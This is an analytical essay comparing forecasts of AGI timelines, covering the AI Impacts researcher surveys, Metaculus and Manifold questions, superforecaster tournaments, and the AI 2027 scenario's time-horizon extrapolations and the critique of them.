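| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
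| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors* also puts that forecast at 37 years from 2022, or 2059, so the difference is probably only rounding.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in the 14 months before October 2023, and by another five in the 14 months after that. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which probably accounts for much of the 13-year shift. Inviting researchers from four new venues does not explain it, because they had similar opinions to respondents from the original two.

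Forecasts for particular skills changed much less. Grace's team asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a Taylor Swift hit. The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents in 2023 seem to have expected AI to outdo people sooner than respondents in 2022 did, while holding similar views on the steps along the way. AI has since written simple Python code and solved famous mathematics problems earlier than respondents expected.

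The surveys give no date for superintelligence, but they ask about the period after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans across all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Multiplying that 60% by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 gives a 30% chance of such AI by 2077. The combined chance would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still lead to such AI by 2077.

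### Every task and every occupation

The two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks, but they were at least 56 years apart in every round. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The groups had 1,714 and 774 people, so chance differences between them are unlikely to explain a gap of decades. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog saw the gap as a stark illustration of a framing effect, in which a question's wording changes the answer.

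The gap is less dramatic in probabilities than in years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method on the 2023 answers and got these results:

| Average probability | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

In 2110 the chance is 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations, a difference of 30 percentage points. In 2051 it is a little over 50% for tasks and 20% for occupations, so the difference is about the same. It turns into decades because the curve for occupations is nearly flat around its midpoint, where a change of a few percentage points can move the 50% year by a decade or more. This probably explains much of the jump in that date from 2136 to 2164 and back to 2116. (It may also be why the rerun gives 2110 and not the published 2116.)

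Still, 30 points is a large difference between two such similar questions. Sarma and colleagues write that the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That contradicts the survey's wording, since AI Impacts told both groups to consider only feasibility. Some respondents may have forgotten the instruction, especially as "full automation of labour" suggests a world in which nobody works. But this would explain the gap only if they forgot it much more often when answering about occupations than about tasks.

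Grace's team also points out that only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The others could allow for a war or some other catastrophe, which would make their dates later. But to explain the gap, the risk of disruption would have to lower the chance of automation by 2051 from 50% to 20%. Disruption would then have to prevent automation in 60% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened by that year. Probably few researchers think a catastrophe on that scale is more likely than not within 30 years.

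The order of the questions seems a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. This directs attention to the hardest cases, and "all" occupations are automatable only when the hardest one is. The answers fit this explanation. Among people who gave probabilities for set years, the median chance that retail sales would be automatable by 2043 was 50%, but the median chance for all occupations by 2073 was only 10%. They must have expected some occupations to take much longer to become automatable, rather than being sceptical about automating jobs in general.

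The date of HLMI should likewise depend on the hardest task, but nobody asked the other group to think of one. If the order of the questions is the main cause, the later date may come from more careful thought about the word "all". People may instead imagine a "task" as something short and self-contained, like translating a page, and an occupation as including responsibility, relationships and years of accumulated context. In that case the two groups were forecasting different events, and the HLMI date is for something easier than HLMI as defined.

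The gap appears in the raw answers too, so fitting curves to them did not create it. Among people who gave a year for a 50% chance, the median was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations.

A third question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with the average forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But this evidence is weak, because human-level performance in areas such as computer vision or translation would not mean AI could do every job. AI Impacts could learn more by asking the same people for both forecasts and having them explain any difference.

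### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace's team also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. Logically, these are two ways of describing the same beliefs, but they produced very different dates. The raw medians for HLMI in 2023 show the effect, since the wait is twice as long for people who gave probabilities:

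| Chance of HLMI | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | In 5 years | In 10 years |
| 50% | In 20 years | In 40 years |

After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace's team got a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years) from the first group and by 2057 (34 years) from the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

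One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it eventually will. A respondent asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero, which was the median answer for full automation. The choice of years may also matter, since someone with no firm opinion could take 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the range the survey designers consider reasonable.

There is no obvious way to tell which group's answers are closer to what researchers believe, so the HLMI date is uncertain by at least a decade, even if the researchers are right. The drop between 2022 and 2023 is better supported. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, and the drop was statistically significant among respondents who gave years.

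### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski changed several steps in the analysis of the 2023 survey and put the chance of a combined milestone, the automation of all tasks or occupations, at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The survey answers were the same, so the difference between the 50% dates of 2047 and 2073 comes entirely from choices about how to process and present those answers.

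Combining the two questions changes the headline result most. Adamczewski treats them as two versions of one question and gives them equal weight, partly because readers were picking one of the two. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations (2116). Anyone who knows the survey through such an article has probably seen only the earlier date.

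Combining the questions makes sense if the answers differ only because of wording, but if respondents pictured two different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski replies that earlier analyses had already merged answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, though these also differ a lot, and that nobody could summarise the survey without some merging. That is a fair point about consistency, but the case for merging the "task" and "occupation" questions is weaker. Years and probabilities are two ways to describe one belief about one event, while "task" and "occupation" might mean different things to respondents.

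Adamczewski also replaced the average probability with the median. In the earlier example of five people, this would lower the chance of HLMI by 2050 from 33% to 5%. Across the whole survey, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, because a minority with extreme views raises the average in the early years and lowers it in the later ones. Adamczewski has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it mostly for a convenient mathematical property.

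The gamma curves fit some respondents' answers badly, because a curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, but using more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly hardly changed the combined results.

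Adamczewski was most confident about showing how much the researchers disagree, a change that affects no date. For the combined milestone, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. On full automation of labour, respondents split into two camps for 2080 and 2100, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%. The average falls between the camps, at a probability few respondents would choose.

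A casual reader of earlier reports could miss how much respondents disagreed, because the graphs had a narrow band around the average curve, which showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band that included 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. The 2023 band was narrower than the 2022 one because more people had answered, not because they agreed more.

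### Who answered, and when

Because 85% or 90% of invited researchers did not take part, those who did may be unusual. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. It adds that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys this large.

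AI Impacts also found that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. That is good evidence about the survey's risk figures but provides little evidence about its dates. The evidence on dates comes from comparing the people who responded with those who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so a more representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

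Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented too. Grace's team invites people who publish at academic venues, and according to Portfolio, these companies have published less and less there in recent years. Their staff see new systems before outsiders do, so leaving them out matters more than leaving out the same number of other researchers. They also have financial and professional reasons to believe in fast progress, so adding them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Grace's team also acknowledges that respondents' expertise in AI research does not make them good at forecasting.

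AI Impacts published the 2042 date 21 months after the respondents had answered. If the HLMI date had kept falling at the pace of the 14 months before the survey, it would have reached about 2035 by publication. Opinion may not have moved so steadily, but 2042 is probably several years later than the date AI researchers would give in late 2026.

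## The Metaculus question on the arrival of AGI

Since August 2020, Metaculus has asked its users to predict when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". About 1,900 people have answered, and they can change their forecasts at any time, so the results can stay more current than a survey's. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. These dates are for when an AI system will pass four specific tests, one of which is building a model car.

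### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can register and answer. Forecasters spread their probability over dates up to the end of 2199 and can leave some for the possibility that AGI arrives later or never. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", giving more weight to recent ones. It publishes the median and the dates by which the combined probability reaches 25% and 75%.

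Metaculus scores its users and tracks their accuracy over time, which encourages them to return and update their forecasts, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. This incentive is weak for AGI, because nobody's forecast gets a final score until the question resolves. 80,000 Hours says the community's good record comes from near-term political and economic events, and suspects that people who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

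### The four conditions

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the question page from March 2026, gives the resolution criteria. A single unified software system has to meet all four conditions, each of which at least some humans can meet.

| Condition | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No well-known demonstration |
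| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No well-known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met in 2024 |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, at the first attempt | Almost certainly within reach |

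OpenAI's o1 model passed 90% on the knowledge questions in 2024, and later models have done better. For programming, a particular result is harder to cite because developers rarely report APPS scores any more. But interview-level problems are the middle of APPS's three difficulty levels, and by the end of 2025 AI could solve 53% of the much harder problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which come from programming competitions.

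The Turing test is harder to assess. Language models have fooled people in conversations of a few minutes, but two hours gives a determined judge far more chances to notice something odd. Judges are also instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. Companies train their models to admit to being AI, so somebody would have to deliberately build one that pretends to be human. This condition could therefore stay unmet because nobody is interested in meeting it, even if the ability exists.

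For the robotics condition, the software can use any suitable robot body, and one successful demonstration is enough. The robot doesn't have to be cheap, fast or reliable. But the robot must handle many small parts in the right order, and robotics has lagged behind what AI can do on a screen.

If the knowledge and programming conditions are no longer obstacles, the median of November 2030 is mostly a forecast of when somebody will demonstrate the other two, which is a much narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

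### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has a second, easier question about the first "weakly general" AI, with a median of 3 September 2027. It also has four conditions, but needs no robot:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended, used to run;
- score 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
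- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Language models have been good enough to pass the pronoun and mathematics tests for years. Most of the remaining difficulties come from the question's detailed conditions. Models train on much of the public internet, which contains far more SAT exams than the question's limit of ten, and a company has little reason to train its best model to play an Atari game from 1984.

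The median for weakly general AI has moved little in four years. It was 2028 at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, and 2026 in 2023. In June 2026 it was 23 June 2028, and the latest value is nine months earlier than that. AI improved enormously over the same period, so the forecast must depend largely on whether anyone will run the awkward tests the question requires.

### How the median moved

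The median for the main question has moved much more. The table's figures for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours. The 2022 figure comes from Rose Hadshar, who wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute about that year's AI forecasts. The rest come from copies of Metaculus's pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
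|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | – |
| October 2022 | – | 2040 | – |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The earliest median date in the table is April 2030, forecast in early 2025. The median then moved later by almost three years, but most of that change reversed within a few months of June 2026. The most recent forecast has the least time remaining until AGI, about four years, compared with about five in early 2025.

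In 2023 the median date was getting steadily earlier, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a straight line to it. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend had continued, the forecast on 9 October 2025 would have been that AGI was arriving that day. Two months before that date, the median on Metaculus was July 2032.

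The line described changes in opinion, and there was no good reason for opinion to keep changing at that pace. If forecasters had known that they would soon expect AGI earlier, they should have moved their dates at once. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, makes the same point about anyone who can guess the direction of their next update in its comparison of forecasts, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*

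FutureSearch also found that every forecaster it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The Metaculus median moved later, from September 2032 in March to February 2033 in June, and moved earlier only after that. Some Metaculus users may have left old forecasts in place. But FutureSearch was comparing dates for the automation of purely cognitive work, so news about software could have moved those dates without making the model-car-assembling robot that the Metaculus question requires seem any closer.

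Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive draw on others. Hadshar quotes teams of forecasters who in 2022 cited the Metaculus median, Cotra's revised date and the AI Impacts survey as reasons for their own forecasts. One team thought it wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for longer. When groups copy one another like this, a single change of mind can show up in several places. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the overall move towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, computing models and forecasting sites.

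### Too strict and too loose

80,000 Hours objects that the Metaculus conditions are too strict because they include robotics. An AI that couldn't control a robot to build things could still do remote office jobs or help with scientific research.

Because all four conditions have to be met, the question resolves on the date the last one is met. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some system will meet the three software conditions by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that AI will be able to assemble the car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 28%. The forecaster could think AGI in the everyday sense is likely by the end of 2028 and still give Metaculus a median in the 2030s.

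Suppose that in 2028 one system can do nearly all office work, run research projects and hold a two-hour conversation without being identified as an AI, but no robot under its control can fit the small parts of the car together until 2031. Most people would probably say that AGI had arrived in 2028. Metaculus would keep the question open until 2031, and a user who had put most of their probability on 2028 would get a poor score.

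Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. None of these solutions counts towards resolving the Metaculus question.

The delay from robotics might still be short, more plausibly months or a few years than decades. A system that can do most research could also work on robots, and Metaculus would accept a single demonstration similar enough to assembling the model car.

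On a third Metaculus question, 357 forecasters give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* AI. Adding medians is unreliable, as the earlier takeoff example showed, and different people answered each question. But the forecasts are still hard to reconcile, because a superintelligence should be able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

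80,000 Hours also objects that the conditions are too loose, because they don't require long projects or original insights. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Exam questions and short coding exercises take a person minutes or hours, whereas an employee has to manage a project for months.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, give a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve the name AGI (*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*). This figure is weak evidence because the market is tiny and its creator will decide the outcome by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

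AI made new mathematical discoveries before anyone had shown it meeting the robotics condition. This weakens the objection that a system could meet every condition without ever having an original idea, which was easy to imagine in 2022. The objection about long projects still holds, because none of the criteria test for them.

### Superforecasters and Samotsvety

Two other groups forecast the arrival of AGI at about the time ChatGPT launched, using conditions similar to those in the Metaculus question. Both groups' definitions differed from Metaculus's and left out robotics, although 80,000 Hours describes both groups as using the Metaculus definition.

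The Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament's conditions for "advanced AI" were a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert knowledge, the APPS problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that replaced the model car in the Metaculus question.

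Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record on geopolitics and technology, used only a Turing test. The AI had to compete against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could also consult experts. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety (2023) warned that judges might be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had become very capable and valuable, and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

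| Group | Date of forecast | Replacement for the robotics test | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | – (robotics required) | 2040 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | An Atari game | 2060 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | An Atari game | 2046 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | None | 2041 |

The superforecasters' median was 20 years later than the Metaculus users', even though their test was probably easier, so differences in the conditions cannot explain the gap. Hadshar's quotations from the teams suggest that forecasters disagreed about which history to extrapolate. Some projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others considered 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed, and some doubted that deep learning could reach AGI without a new breakthrough.

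The superforecasters' 90% range was also very wide, from 2035 to 2120. 80,000 Hours gives 2048 as their date for a 25% chance. This is presumably interpolated, because they were asked only for the dates at which the chance would reach 5%, 50% and 95%. A straight line from 5% in 2035 to 50% in 2060 gives a similar date, 2046. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress in their shorter-term forecasts, and by more than the experts did.

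Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group's median of 2041 dates from January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, though it is sometimes dated January 2026. It is therefore not evidence that good forecasters still expected AGI around 2041 after seeing the AI of 2025.

The 28% chance of AGI by 2030 that 80,000 Hours attributes to Samotsvety probably comes from a reanalysis by Atkinson, who was updating a literature review for Epoch AI. Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, much as AI Impacts does, and combined the curves by averaging the odds instead of the probabilities. This lowered the chance for 2030 from 31% to 28% and moved the median from 2041 to 2043. The choice of method matters much less here than in the AI Impacts survey because Samotsvety's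 forecasters disagreed less.

A few months earlier, the same group had given AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042. Samotsvety attributes the change to more time spent thinking, hands-on experience with new models, and a shift from general base rates towards imagining how AI would progress year by year. The group also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Metaculus users seem to share this concern, since a war over Taiwan had 84 votes in March 2026, the most of any factor displayed on the AGI question page.

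### How the resolution rule changes the forecast

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria word for word. In April 2026 its mean forecast was 2036, while the Metaculus median that spring was about 2033. The two numbers needn't conflict, because the mean and median of the same forecast can differ.

Other Manifold markets use much looser wording. *Forecasting AGI* compares the Metaculus question with one that defines AGI as being able in theory to perform any intellectual task that a human can. It finds this definition closer to what people mean by the term, and suggests that the different rules may explain why the two sites' forecasts differ. The looser wording drops the model-car test, but traders then have to predict how whoever resolves the market will interpret "any intellectual task".

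How a question resolves can also depend on what a company announces. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as "no". To forecast this, users had to consider OpenAI's publicity and legal interests as well as GPT-5's abilities. A company could call an unremarkable model AGI or decline to make the claim about a remarkable one, so a forecaster could think an announcement unlikely and still think the capability likely.

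Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered several versions of the AGI question, which allows a rough comparison of forecasts under different resolution rules. For the version with four technical conditions, linear interpolation between their 5% and 50% dates implies about a 32% chance by 2050. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed.

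In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or change the world just as profoundly. More people answered this survey than the original question, and they had no reward for accuracy. Still, 13% by 2070 is so far below 50% by 2060 that many of them must have thought AI could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing human workers.

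## How the AI 2027 scenario arrived at its year

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues released on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that can write code, then AI that can do AI research, and then superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their calculations alongside the scenario, whereas Metaculus users don't have to explain the dates they give.

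Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written a five-year forecast that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

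### The story's dates and the authors' dates

In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, its AI passes human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

By the time *AI 2027* was finished, none of its authors had 2027 as a median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that year the most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

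The supplement on coding, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gives more exact figures for when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Three forecasters from FutureSearch added their own estimates.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| Alexander and other team members | Intelligence explosion | Late 2020s or early 2030s | – |
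| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

To reach the superhuman coder milestone, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every research engineer it employs, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments, but people can still decide which experiments are worth doing.

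### METR's time horizon

Both of the supplement's methods rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure weeks before the scenario came out.

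METR collected tasks in software and AI research that take people between a few seconds and about eight hours, and timed people with relevant expertise as they did them. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. This length, called the model's time horizon, measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long the AI works. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that models finished these tasks about five times faster than people did.

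The 50% threshold greatly affects the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the lower figure.

The human times are also uncertain. METR takes a task's length to be the average time of the people who succeeded at it, so failed attempts don't count. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons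 without changing their growth rate. METR may have had stronger people doing the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate, but this has not been tested.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that models have since outgrown the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's first estimate was seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, though the few models then available from 2024 onward already suggested about 3.5.

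### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

For their simpler forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend until it reached a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% success and assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run and recent rates.

Jurkovic and Lifland set very different targets. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, or 250 hours. Lifland thought six months might be enough on real projects, but he set the target on METR's scale at ten years, or 20,000 hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people it timed were not the best in the field.

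They were also unsure whether the trend would stay steady. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, another 45% to an accelerating trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slowing one. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Starting in March 2025, the central estimates give these waits and dates:

| Target | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
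|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 250 hours | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| Lifland, 20,000 hours | 16 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the date by more than two years on the constant trend but by less than eight months on the accelerating trend.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the target was reached, which brings the date forward on every version of the trend. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

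### The dispute over the accelerating curve

The best-known critique came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and had planned to ignore the scenario, until almost a million people visited its website within weeks. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out a strange property of the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for all of them is a geometric series with a finite sum:

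4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months. The first 10 take 29 months, the first 20 take just under 40, and the first 50 take 44.8. The horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond, and whether the target is a month of work or a trillion years. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the published code. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated runs use other curves.

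An infinite value does not by itself invalidate the model, which stops using the curve once the curve reaches the target. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this one.

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument was that each doubling of task length demands fewer new skills than the last. For people, going from one-day to two-day tasks seems a bigger step than going from one-month to two-month tasks. They also cited the faster growth since 2024. titotal replied that AI models learn from examples, which are much scarcer for year-long projects than for short tasks. He added that the recent growth could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

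titotal also showed how little the data could settle. METR had only 11 data points, and two different accelerating curves fitted them about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Other plausible curves gave dates for Jurkovic's target from mid-2026 to never. Simply continuing METR's long-run trend gave 2031 for Jurkovic's target and 2035 for Lifland's.

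Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. One mistake was that a graph the team had promoted as an illustration of the forecast did not represent what the model produced. He agreed that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He thought the case for acceleration was stronger for very long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even assuming no built-in acceleration, he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. He also argued that any forecast of this kind had to rely on judgement, because there was too little data to validate every important factor. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, likewise finds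 that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

titotal is right about what determines the date on the accelerating curve. It comes mostly from the 4.5 months and the 10%, and hardly at all from what AI could do in 2025. The original model allowed for uncertainty about the 4.5 months but treated the 10% as exact. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, Lifland's target would move from April 2028 to June 2029. Lifland is also right that nobody can avoid choosing a curve, since even a constant doubling time is an assumption about the future.

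METR's later measurements allow a rough check. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time would give a horizon of about 22 hours by November 2026, and the accelerating curve would give about 48. METR measured 27 hours, which is closer to the constant trend. This is weak evidence, because METR changed its tasks in between and each horizon has a wide margin of error. The curves would also diverge much more in 2027 and 2028.

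### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to a second forecast, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that people get about eight hours each to do. It then adds the time AI would need to go from doing well on these tidy tasks to doing the real work of an AI company's engineers.

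The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. These are their medians:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Manage with vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
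| Learn the company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are approximate because medians don't add exactly, but they show where the forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch expected month-long projects to be slightly easier for AI than the other forecasters expected, and vague goals and large codebases to be much harder. Its forecasters noted that AI agents checked their score on RE-Bench about ten times as often as human experts did, so losing that feedback could hurt AI's performance more than humans'.

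The last row before the total matters because forecasters tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they knew about. *Comments on AI 2027* discusses this objection and accepts that people once wrongly thought chess required general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than the milestones in this list. An allowance of three to six months still looks small for a list that nobody could test.

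Calendar time is shorter than these totals because, in the model, AI speeds up research as it crosses the gaps. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. titotal found that Lifland's median would be four years later without this speed-up.

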